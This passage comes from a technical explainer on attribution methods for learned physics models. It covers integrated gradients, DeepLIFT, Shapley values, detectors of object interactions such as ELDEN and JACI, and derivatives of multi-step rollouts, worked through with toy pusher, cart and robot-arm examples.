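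DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the activity inside the network for the two inputs. For each unit it computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. A chain rule combines the multipliers from an input x through intermediate units y to an output z:

m(x→z) = Σ m(x→y) · m(y→z), summed over the units y

The score is the combined multiplier times xᵢ − rᵢ. A network could compute the block's position as 5 + ReLU(p + u − 5), where ReLU passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Between the reference and the actual input, the value entering the ReLU rises from −4 to 1 and the value leaving it rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/5 and the scores are again 0.4 and 0.6. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, so it is faster than integrated gradients.

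However, DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a network computes its output. For any starting position up to 4, the formula 5 + ReLU(p − 4 + ReLU(u − 1)) gives the same predictions. The multiplier is 2/3 for the inner ReLU and 1/4 for the outer one, so the score for p is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and the score for u is 3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.5. Integrated gradients still gives 0.4 and 0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because two training runs could produce the same function but different scores.

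These calculations use DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. An alternative, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately, which matters when inputs offset each other inside the network. Suppose a gripper's hold on an object equals the weaker of its two finger forces, and one force rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule credit only the weaker finger. RevealCancel gives each finger half the credit, as Shapley values do. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the even split because both fingers matter, while Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice somewhat subjective.

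### Shapley values and two approximations

Let v(S) be the prediction when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i does.

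If p switches first, the pusher stands still at 3 and the block stays at 5. Switching u then moves the block to 6, so u gets the whole effect. If u switches first, the pusher moves from 1 to 4 and doesn't reach the block. Switching p then moves the block to 6, so p gets the whole effect. The Shapley values average over the two orders, so p and u get 0.5 each.

An exact calculation requires a prediction for every subset of the inputs, or about 2.1 billion predictions per transition for the arm model's 31 inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced two approximations under the name SHAP.

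Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear formula to the predictions, with one coefficient per input. A set of k inputs gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula must match the reference prediction and the actual prediction exactly. For the pusher, the two coefficients must add up to 1. Switching either input alone changes nothing, so the regression also tries to keep each coefficient near 0. The best compromise is 0.5 each, the exact Shapley values. With many inputs, the sampling makes the result approximate.

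Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. It is much faster, so Cibula and colleagues chose it for the arm. But the chain rule is only an approximation when the network isn't linear. In the first pusher network, the ReLU has a single input, so Deep SHAP gives the DeepLIFT scores of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the Shapley values.

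| Method | Scores for (p, u), reference p = 1, u = 0 | Scores for (p, u), reference p = 3, u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times change | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, first network | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Neither mathematical axioms nor physics determines the right way to divide credit among features. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy their three requirements, while Sundararajan and colleagues derive integrated gradients from a different list. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new sets of axioms instead. In the physical case, the block moved because the pusher started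 close enough and moved far enough, and the mechanics provide no basis for assigning a percentage of the cause to either condition.

### Choosing the reference input

The reference can matter more than the method. In the table's last column, the reference pusher also starts at 3, so the starting position makes no difference and the whole effect is attributed to the movement. Both columns are correct. The first explains why the block ended further along than it would have if a different pusher had stood still at 1, and the second shows the effect of this pusher's movement.

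The second comparison, which keeps the recorded state and replaces only the action with doing nothing, is usually better for reading the effect of an action. One could also run it on the real system by restoring the state and withholding the action.

An action of zero doesn't always mean doing nothing, though. Zero torque lets an arm fall under its own weight, and if actions are target postures, zero moves every joint to an angle of zero. In the arm study, actions are changes in joint angles, so zero does keep the arm still.

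State variables have no obvious neutral value. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal, such as a black image for an object recogniser, but position 0 on a track is a position like any other. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", which at least makes the choice explicit.

An average of the recordings can be a poor reference because it may describe an impossible state. If a cube lies on the table in half the recordings and hangs from a magnet 40 cm up in the rest, the average state has the cube floating at a height of 20 cm with the magnet half on. Computing scores against many recorded states and then averaging the scores is safer. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes Deep SHAP as extending DeepLIFT in this way. The result then depends on the mix of references.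 With equal numbers of reference pushers standing at 1 and at 3, the Shapley values become 0.25 and 0.75.

An unsuitable reference can also hide a real effect. Suppose a cart's motor has a direction switch d, which is 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards, and a throttle u, and the velocity changes by d · u. The actual input is d = 1 and u = 1, and the reference is d = −1 and u = 0. Changing the throttle to its actual value contributes −1 if done before changing the direction, and 1 if done after. The throttle's Shapley value is therefore zero, and integrated gradients also give zero, although the cart wouldn't accelerate without the throttle. *Null importance* (2026) warns of such cancellations in general. If the reference had the switch already set to forwards, the throttle would score 1.

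### Redundant inputs

The state in the arm study included both the joint angles and the position of the tip, which follows from the angles. Such redundancy lets equally accurate models divide the credit differently. Take an arm with one joint and a one-metre link, close to horizontal. The height h of its tip in metres is then almost equal to the joint angle θ in radians, and a change a in the angle raises the tip by about a. All these models fit:

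| Model | Score for h | Score for θ |
|---|---|---|
| h' = h + a | 0.2 | 0 |
| h' = θ + a | 0 | 0.2 |
| h' = 10h − 9θ + a | 2 | −1.8 |

The scores are for h = θ = 0.2 with a reference of zero. No recording can show which model is right, since h and θ never differ. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) calculate that if n inputs have only d independent directions of variation, a model can change along n(n − d) dimensions without affecting its output on the data. The arm's seven angles and six tip coordinates are 13 inputs with seven independent directions, so there are 78 such dimensions.

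The training method affects which model you get. Chen and colleagues note that a Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group, while an Elastic Net, which also penalises their squares, spreads weight across the group.

The scores for h and θ add up to 0.2 in every row, so one remedy is to switch the two inputs together and report a single score for the pair. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that single-input scores can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, whereas group scores can succeed.

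Redundancy also leads some methods to evaluate the model on arm positions that can't exist. A Shapley calculation may combine the joint angles from one recording with the tip position from another. Integrated gradients has a similar problem because it follows a straight line between two inputs. If a one-metre arm swings from pointing right to pointing up, the midpoint of that line has the joint at 45 degrees but the tip only 71 cm from the joint. Such inputs never appear in the training data, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary.

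Keeping the recorded state and switching only the actions avoids impossible arms. It also stops redundancy among state variables from affecting the action scores, because those variables stay fixed. The actions must still be plausible in that state, so this doesn't help with a model trained on the braking operator, whose push always depends on the velocity.

### The dispute over Shapley values

When the reference is a collection of recordings, each of the three ways of filling in missing inputs corresponds to its own definition of v(S). Marginal values are true to the model, and conditional values are true to the data. In these formulas, E is an average, X is a randomly drawn input and "do" marks an intervention.

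- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The braking operator shows how much they can differ. Suppose the model has learned the true equation, v' = v + 0.1u, the average velocity in the recordings is zero, and the operator pushes with u = −2v. At a velocity of 1, the push is −2 and the model predicts a next velocity of 0.8.

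| Version | Score for velocity | Score for push |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The conditional version gives the backward push a positive score because backward pushes accompany forward motion. The causal version attributes part of the braking's effect to the velocity because the operator braked in response to it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They distinguish a model's inputs from the real-world quantities those inputs represent. We can change one input while holding the others fixed, whatever the causal relations between the quantities, so intervening on the inputs leads to the marginal formula. They also object that if two inputs always match in the data, conditional values can give the one the model ignores as much credit as the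 one it uses.

Their numerical tests are less persuasive because they measure errors against each coefficient times the input's distance from its average. For a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the tests could hardly have favoured the conditional version.

Frye and colleagues reply that marginal values depend on what a model does with impossible inputs. They built a test with 20 inputs that are normally all near 0 or all near 1. In rare outliers, the first five inputs take the opposite value from the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should give those five inputs the highest scores. Marginal values are computed by mixing values from different recordings, which itself created outliers in this test. They failed to rank the five inputs highest in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, while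 conditional values failed far less often.

They also fine-tuned an income model to stop depending on a person's sex. It still made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, presumably by using other inputs that reveal sex, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both models. That stability is useful for auditing discrimination but can be a weakness when checking a forward model. The false equation v' = −0.4u also fits the operator's recordings, and its conditional scores are also 0.4 and 0.4, so you can't detect the mistake from them. Its marginal scores are 0 and 0.8, which would look wrong to anyone who expects braking to slow the cart.

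Heskes and colleagues object to both marginal and conditional values. Marginal values leave out indirect effects, so they give the bike-rental model that uses only the temperature the same scores for an autumn day and a winter day at 13 degrees, although that is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Conditional values include indirect associations but don't distinguish causation from a common cause. Frye and colleagues had proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes switch before their effects. For the braking cart, these would give the velocity 0.8 and the push 0. Heskes and colleagues show that adding a causal link of zero strength can change asymmetric scores, in their example from 1/4 for each of two inputs to 0 for one and 1/2 for the other.

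Chen and colleagues tested their view that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. In a loan model, they set the highest-scoring inputs to their averages, to mimic applicants trying to improve their chances. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the inputs were ranked by marginal values than by conditional values. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and ranking the genes by conditional values in a Lasso model identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Conditional values spread credit among correlated genes, which helped because the model had dropped some true causes in favour of genes correlated with them. With distractors in the state, the same spreading would give credit to variables that have no effect.

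*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes this choice as often the most consequential in a Shapley analysis. Users can also overlook it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree-based models, use marginal values by default.

For the effect of an action, marginal values are the best of the three because they describe how the model responds when a planner chooses the action. Conditional values also reflect how the old controller chose actions, and causal values require a graph that may also include that behavior. The choice would matter less with better data. If the recorded actions are random and independent of one another and of the state, and the analyst keeps the state fixed, all three give the same action scores.

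### What the impossibility theorems prove

With integrated gradients or SHAP, a positive score for a push doesn't guarantee that pushing harder would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't guarantee that the push is irrelevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these inferences are unsafe in general for any method that is complete and linear, as both of these are. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

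Suppose a push of 2 raises a cart's velocity by 2, but a push of 3 makes the wheels slip and raises the velocity by only 1. With no push as the reference, a complete method must give the push of 3 a score of 1, even though the function slopes downwards there and pushing harder would make the cart slower.

The main theorem generalises this. For any score for an input, and any behaviour of the model as that input varies within a small range around its actual value, some model has both. So no rule for guessing the behaviour from the score can beat random guessing across all models. The rule's worst-case rates of correctly detecting one behaviour and its alternative add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

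The proof assumes that the reference puts some weight outside the small range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks generally meet the second assumption if the behaviour inside the range is also piecewise linear. Linear models don't meet it, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

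This is a worst-case result, and a network trained on smooth physics may be far from the worst case. But the failures also occur outside contrived models. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and used attribution scores to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the models was a forward model, so the error rates may not carry over to forward models.

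Despite the theorems, a score is still valid as a comparison between the model's predictions for the input and for the reference. If only the push differs from the reference, a score of 1 means that the model predicts a velocity 1 higher than with no push. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For changes in between, they recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the input. This takes little compute with a forward model, since trying 20 values for each of the arm's eight actions requires only 160 predictions per state.

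### Units and the form of the output

A gradient depends on the input's units. If the pusher's movement is in centimetres while positions remain in metres, the gradient for u falls from 1 to 0.01, and a ranking by gradients puts u far below p. The other methods' scores don't change, because the difference from the reference grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. Those methods are therefore safer for ranking inputs, although rescaling the data before training can still lead the network to learn a different function.

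Scores also scale with the output. If training divides each predicted variable by its standard deviation, multiplying the scores by the same number recovers physical units. Leaving them in standard deviations makes the columns of an attribution map easier to compare, but the result depends on which standard deviation is used. Suppose a cart's position has a standard deviation of 2 m over the recordings, and its change from one step to the next has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A contribution of 0.01 m is then 0.5 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second.

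Many networks compute a probability, such as the chance of contact, by squashing an unlimited number into the range from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing scores for the number before squashing, because an input's score for the probability can shrink even as the inputs grow. In their example, one input at 50 raises the probability from 0.5 almost to 1 and gets a score of 0.5. When that input and a second one are both 100, the probability can't rise any further, so the two inputs split the same increase and each gets only 0.25.

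Many forward models predict the change in state instead of the next state. The next state is the current state plus the change, so integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and marginal Shapley values give the same scores for both, except that predicting the next state adds xᵢ − rᵢ to each variable's score for its own next value. The action scores are therefore the same in both forms. A map of the scores for the change is easier to read, because the added terms can be much larger than the other scores.

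Conditional Shapley values lack this advantage because they credit the action for what it reveals about the current state. For the braking operator at a velocity of 1, the push gets a conditional score of 0.4 for the next velocity but −0.1 for the change in velocity.

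## Finding which objects affect each other at a given moment

An attribution map averaged over a whole recording can hide an influence that is rarely active, as it did with the arm's magnet. Drawing an arrow for every influence that ever occurs doesn't show which ones are active at a given moment. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* gives the example of billiards. Any ball might hit any other at some point, so a graph for the whole game connects every pair of balls, although few touch at any one moment. An analyst therefore needs a separate graph of the local dependencies at each moment. Methods for finding these dependencies usually group the state variables into objects and decide, for each pair, whether one object is affecting the other's next state.

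### An obstacle that could have mattered

It isn't obvious what "affecting" should mean here. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pusher that moves two units right along a line. It starts at position 49 and pushes a block from 50 to 52. An obstacle stands behind the pusher at 20.

Philosophers and computer scientists call the causes of a particular event its actual causes. On the usual definitions, one event is an actual cause of another if, roughly, both happened and the second would have turned out differently if the first had been different. The obstacle passes this test because the block would have stopped if the obstacle had been right in front of it. An obstacle three million metres away would pass too, so every object in a room becomes a cause of every push. Chuck and colleagues compare this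 with a well-known puzzle about flowers that wither because nobody watered them, where the definition makes the Queen of England a cause because she could have watered them.

Chuck and colleagues solve this by dividing the possible states into regions. As long as the state stays within a region, the outcome depends only on that region's set of variables. An object counts as a cause only if it belongs to the set for the region that contains the actual state. When the obstacle is far away, that set contains the pusher but not the obstacle. Many divisions would work, so they choose the one that needs the fewest variables, added up over all states. They tried this on a mover with four possible positions and an obstacle with three. The method identified the obstacle as a cause only in the two of the 12 combinations where it blocked the mover.

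In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) ask whether the agent could influence an object from the current state. If a robot arm right next to a cube moves away and leaves it standing, they still count the agent as having influence, because a different action would have knocked the cube over. They acknowledge that their method can't tell whether an individual action was a cause. It can therefore help a planner that needs to know what it could influence, but it can't show an investigator what made a particular cube fall.

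### Five kinds of detector

**Attention weights.** Attention is a network component that computes a weighted sum of information from all the objects. CoDA, the method in the billiards paper, trains a network with attention to predict the next state, multiplies the weights across its layers, and draws an arrow wherever the product exceeds a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the network already computes the weights. A weight of zero means that no information passes through that connection, but later layers may ignore information that passes with a large weight. The threshold is also hard to choose. The CoDA paper uses 0.05 in a game where the detector's accuracy could be checked, and 0.02, picked by inspection, in a version of Pong.

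CoDA uses the graphs to make extra training data. If two balls aren't affecting each other, it can combine the motion of one with the motion of the other from a different recording. Adding 25,000 artificial transitions to 25,000 real ones from Pong raised an agent's success rate from 13 to 44 per cent. In the other game, agents did even better when the artificial data came from the simulator's true graphs, so the detector's mistakes reduced performance.

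**Derivatives.** Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *ELDEN*, take the probability that a model assigns to an object's actual next state, and compute its derivative with respect to each input. They report an influence if

|∂p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ≥ ε

where sᵢ is the state of one object, s′ⱼ is the next state of another, and ε is a threshold. During training they also penalise large derivatives, to suppress false ones.

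For continuous variables, this formula gives a derivative of zero whenever the prediction is perfect, no matter how strong the influence. The model predicts a bell curve with mean μ and a fixed variance of 1, so the derivative is p · (s′ⱼ − μ) · ∂μ/∂sᵢ, where the middle factor is the prediction error. Using the derivative of μ itself would avoid the problem, and the code may do so, but the paper describes the derivative of the probability.

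**Conditional mutual information.** Seitzer and colleagues measure how much an object's next state depends on the action:

C(s) = average over actions a of KL[ p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. The method draws 64 random actions, predicts the outcome of each, and averages the KL divergence of each prediction from the mixture of all 64. If the object is out of reach, the predictions agree and the score is 0. If half the actions would push it to one clearly different place, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If only one of the 64 would, the score is about 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss that influence.

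This score covers only the influence of actions. For pairs of objects, Hu and colleagues hid one object at a time and tested the same log ratio that Causal Dynamics Learning uses, but calculated it for single transitions instead of averaging it. Suppose an obstacle stops a pushed block in 10 per cent of otherwise similar states. With the obstacle hidden, the model gives the block a 0.9 probability of moving freely. If the block does move freely, the obstacle's score is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the obstacle stops it, the score is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. A distant obstacle therefore gets a small positive score, which a suitable threshold would remove.

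**Learned invariant sets.** Searching every possible division of the states is impractical in a large system, so Chuck and colleagues train two networks together in a method called JACI. For each state, one network chooses which objects to keep, and the other predicts the outcome from those objects alone. Training minimises the number of objects kept plus β times the prediction error. Keeping an object lowers this total only if leaving it out would increase the error by more than 1/β, so β sets how large an effect must be for the object to be kept. Training can get stuck on keeping every object or none.

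**Removing an object.** Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare the actual outcome with what the model predicts if an object doesn't exist. They report an interaction if removing the object makes the actual outcome sufficiently less likely. When the obstacle's position is only hidden, the model's prediction must still include the chance that the obstacle blocks the push. Removing the obstacle eliminates that chance, so the model can predict a free push with certainty, and the distant obstacle's score falls from 0.11 to 0.

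The model has to learn what happens when an object is absent, ideally from recordings in which different objects are missing. Without such recordings, the researchers look for transitions in which a simple model can predict an object's next state from its current state alone. They assume that nothing else was affecting the object at the time, so they can delete other objects from the input without changing the correct prediction. A second network learns to reproduce the results of the removal test, which makes the method faster to use.

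Removing one object at a time can miss redundant causes. If either of two stops is enough to hold a sliding block in place, removing just one changes nothing, so by this test neither stop affects the block.

### How well ELDEN's derivatives worked

Hu and colleagues tested their detector in three simulated environments. In Thawing, an agent on a grid moves a frozen fish from a refrigerator to a sink. In CarWash, also on a grid, it soaks a rag, cleans a car and then washes the rag. In Kitchen, a robot arm melts butter in a pot and cooks a meatball. A script designed to produce every possible dependency collected 500,000 transitions in each environment. The researchers trained each detector three times and compared its findings on 50 new episodes with the simulator's record of what affected what. At most 3 per cent of pairs were active.

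They used two measures, AUC and F1. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random active pair scores higher than a random inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1, as before, combines the share of findings that are correct with the share of active pairs found. They report the best F1 across all thresholds, which an analyst without the right answers might not reach.

| Detector | Thawing AUC | Thawing F1 | CarWash AUC | CarWash F1 | Kitchen AUC | Kitchen F1 |
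|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELDEN | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information, object hidden | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Attention weights | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask on inputs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask on attention | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

ELDEN had the highest AUC everywhere, but mutual information had a higher F1 than ELDEN in all three environments, and attention weights had a higher F1 than both in Thawing. Mutual information is slower because it needs an extra prediction for each hidden object. F1 is more relevant for reading a causal graph, since AUC also depends on how well a detector orders pairs far below any sensible threshold. An F1 of 0.25 is poor, because if a detector with that score made as many false findings as it missed active pairs, three quarters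 of its findings would be wrong.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret, though. If 3 per cent of pairs are active, a random ranking can reach an F1 of only about 0.06. Yet the mask on inputs scored 0.40 in Thawing with an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. Perhaps it ranked a few active pairs at the top and the rest badly, or the researchers calculated F1 over a set with a larger share of active pairs. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how often a finding would be right.

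Without the penalty on derivatives, ELDEN's AUC fell to 0.57 in Thawing and 0.54 in CarWash, but only to 0.64 in Kitchen. The best penalty was 100 times stronger in Thawing than in Kitchen. In Kitchen, a penalty of 0.1 gave an AUC of 0.55, which is worse than with no penalty. The scores in the table match the best setting for each environment, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

ELDEN also relied on Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of records. In the two grid environments, a refrigerator door is either open or closed, so a derivative with respect to the door isn't defined. Mixup creates records in which the door is, say, 30 per cent open, so the network has a slope to learn. With neither Mixup nor the penalty, the AUC was 0.48 in Thawing and 0.44 in CarWash, no better than guessing.

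The researchers tested the threshold only through its effect on exploration. ELDEN rewards an agent for visiting states where several trained models give different graphs, and in CarWash a badly chosen threshold could make the agent fail completely. With suitable settings, ELDEN was the only exploration method in the main comparison that learned to complete CarWash, Kitchen and a crafting game. A mediocre detector can evidently still help an agent explore, probably because its mistakes only waste some of the agent's time.

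### Comparing the detectors

Seitzer and colleagues got much better scores for their own detector, which predicts when an agent can influence an object. On a simple sliding task and a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, its AUC was 1.00 and 0.97, and its F1 was 0.95 and 0.89. Attention weights had an AUC of only 0.42 and 0.46. The simulator's own contact signal reached only 0.89 and 0.79, presumably because an arm can influence an object it isn't touching yet but could reach within the next step. This problem is easier than ELDEN's, which covers every pair of objects. The robot-arm labels were also approximate, since they came from an estimate of how far the arm could move in one step.

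In the JACI paper, Chuck and colleagues tested four detectors on a two-dimensional version of the pushing example and on a small version of Breakout, a game in which a ball bounces off a paddle to hit bricks. The error rates were:

| Detector | Pushing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| JACI | 13% | 3.6% |
| Derivatives | 22% | 10% |
| Attention weights | 39% | 16% |
| Replacing an object's state with random values | 41% | 35% |

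They chose the derivative threshold using the true causes, so derivatives would probably do worse in practice. They also tried ELDEN's penalty, which made little difference. Random replacement probably failed because, like some Shapley calculations, it creates states unlike any in the training data.

JACI did less well in the later paper, which compared it with removing objects. The table gives error rates for the better of two network designs for the removal method. Neural Contextual Decomposition is an earlier method for finding local independence.

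| Task | Removing objects | JACI | Derivatives | Attention weights | Neural Contextual Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 28.6% | 25.3% |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4% | 30.6% | 24% | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 16.9% | 47.5% | 39.8% | 14.3% |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% | 40.9% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 39.2% |

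Removing objects had the lowest error rate in every row, although its lead over JACI in robot pushing was within the margin of error. Its error rate was high, at 25.1 per cent, on artificial data in which six variables could influence an outcome, compared with 27.3 per cent for JACI.

Each of these papers introduces a detector and finds that it does best on at least one measure. Some of the differences may come from tuning, since researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than its competitors. The evidence against raw attention weights is fairly consistent, since they did badly in most of the tests. The choice between removal, JACI and mutual information is less clear. ELDEN's version of mutual information isn't in either of the last two tables, and ELDEN's test is the only one of the three that kept the natural share of active pairs.

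### Why most findings can be false

In both of their papers, Chuck and colleagues reweighted the test data so that about half of the cases were interactions. Without this, a detector that never reports an interaction would have a very low error rate. But interactions are rare in the original recordings, occurring less than 10 per cent of the time in the pushing task, less than 1 per cent in Breakout, and between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent in many of the tasks in the later paper.

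The share of active pairs, or base rate, strongly affects how reliable a detector's findings are. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pairs are active, and that a detector finds 70 per cent of active pairs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of inactive ones. It will report 21 true influences and 97 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its findings will be correct. If 500 pairs were active, the same detector would report 350 true influences and 50 false ones, and 88 per cent of its findings would be correct.

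The removal method's error rate of 5.1 per cent for robot pushing is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the paper doesn't separate false alarms from missed interactions. If 0.5 per cent of pairs were active and both error rates were 5 per cent, 100,000 pairs would produce 475 true findings and 4,975 false ones, so fewer than one finding in ten would be correct. The findings would be far more reliable if nearly all the errors were missed interactions, so researchers should report the two rates separately.

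An analyst can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more of the active pairs. In the example with 30 active pairs, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent to report as many true influences as false ones, assuming it still found 70 per cent of the active pairs. The right balance depends on the use. For CoDA, a missed interaction is worse than a false alarm, because the method might combine motions from objects that were touching, while a false alarm only stops it from making some artificial data.

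Contact often lasts for several steps, so another option is to accept an influence only if the detector reports it at two consecutive steps. If the detector's errors at the two steps were independent, this rule would accept about 15 true influences and 10 false ones. But consecutive states are nearly the same, so a model that makes a mistake in one will probably repeat it in the next. The rule would also miss a ball's bounce if it lasted only one step.

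Excluding pairs that couldn't plausibly interact is often more effective. For its robot tasks, CoDA replaced the learned detector with a distance rule that treats the gripper and an object as independent if they are more than 10 cm apart. Suppose a rule like this cut the 1,000 pairs to 100 without losing any of the 30 active ones. The same detector would then report 21 true influences and seven false ones, so 75 per cent of its detections would be correct. But a distance rule can miss real influences between distant objects, such as a wall switch that turns on a stove across the room.

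## Tracing effects over several predicted steps

Many effects take longer than one step to appear. A push on the cart doesn't change its position at the next step, but it makes a large difference to where the cart is a few seconds later. An analyst can measure a delayed effect by running a rollout and differentiating its last prediction with respect to the first action.

### Multiplying one-step Jacobians

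Split the one-step Jacobian into two parts. The matrix A holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, and B holds those with respect to the action. A small change δ in the first action changes the next state by B₀δ. The second step turns this into a change of A₁B₀δ, the third into A₂A₁B₀δ, and so on. After n steps, the derivative of the state with respect to the first action is

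∂sₙ/∂a₀ = Aₙ₋₁ ⋯ A₂ A₁ B₀

For a nonlinear model, each matrix has to come from the state that the rollout has reached at that step. The formula holds all later actions fixed. For the cart, it gives these effects per unit of push:

| Steps after the push | Effect on position | Effect on velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

The product adds up the effects along every path through the causal graph, where the effect along one path is the derivatives on its arrows multiplied together. After two steps, only one path leads from the push to the position. It goes through the velocity and contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After three steps there are two such paths, because the extra velocity moves the cart during both the second step and the third.

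For a model with millions of inputs, these matrices would be too large to store. Backpropagation avoids storing them by starting from a single number, such as the final position, and working backwards through the steps. One backward pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every variable at every earlier step.

### The sampling interval

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how often the recordings sample the system. Suppose the cart's recorder saves only every second step, and the push stays constant in between. A model fitted to these recordings would learn

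x' = x + 0.2v + 0.01u

v' = v + 0.2u

The graph now has an arrow from the push to the position. That arrow is correct, since a push moves the cart within two steps, but the graph no longer shows that the effect passes through the velocity.

Longer intervals between recordings can add most of the possible arrows to a graph. In a row of ten tanks that each drain into the next, a tank's level after one short step depends only on its own earlier level and that of the tank above, which makes 19 arrows. If the recorder saves only every ninth step, water from the first tank can reach the last between recordings, so each level also depends on all the tanks above, and the graph has 55 arrows.

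The length of a single prediction step varies widely among learned weather models. *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) uses GraphCast, which predicts six hours at a time, and Pangu-Weather, run in 24-hour steps. A wind of 20 metres per second carries air about 430 km in six hours and 1,700 km in 24. Pangu-Weather's one-step Jacobian should therefore link places that are too far apart to be linked in GraphCast's. An analyst comparing the two should first multiply four successive GraphCast Jacobians together to cover the same 24 hours.

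### How errors grow

A shorter interval shows more of the intermediate links, but it takes more steps to cover the same time, and the errors in the one-step derivatives multiply. If a model overestimates an effect by 5 per cent at every step, its estimate after 20 steps is too large by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or 2.65. If it underestimates by 5 per cent at every step, its estimate is only 36 per cent of the true effect. The errors will tend to have the same sign, because the same network makes every prediction, often in similar states. If their signs were random, they would partly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 1.25.

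Some errors hardly grow over many steps. Suppose the cart model's derivative for the direct effect of the push on the position is 0.004, but the true value is zero. The estimated effect after two steps is then 0.014 instead of 0.01, which is 40 per cent too large. After 100 steps it is 0.994 instead of 0.99, still 0.004 too large, because the error enters only once.

If the false 0.004 is the effect of position on velocity, it creates a feedback loop in which the further along the cart is, the more it speeds up. The estimated effect of the push on position is then exact after two steps, 2 per cent too large after 20 and 76 per cent too large after 100. Both mistakes would look equally small in a check of one-step derivatives.

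### Chaos

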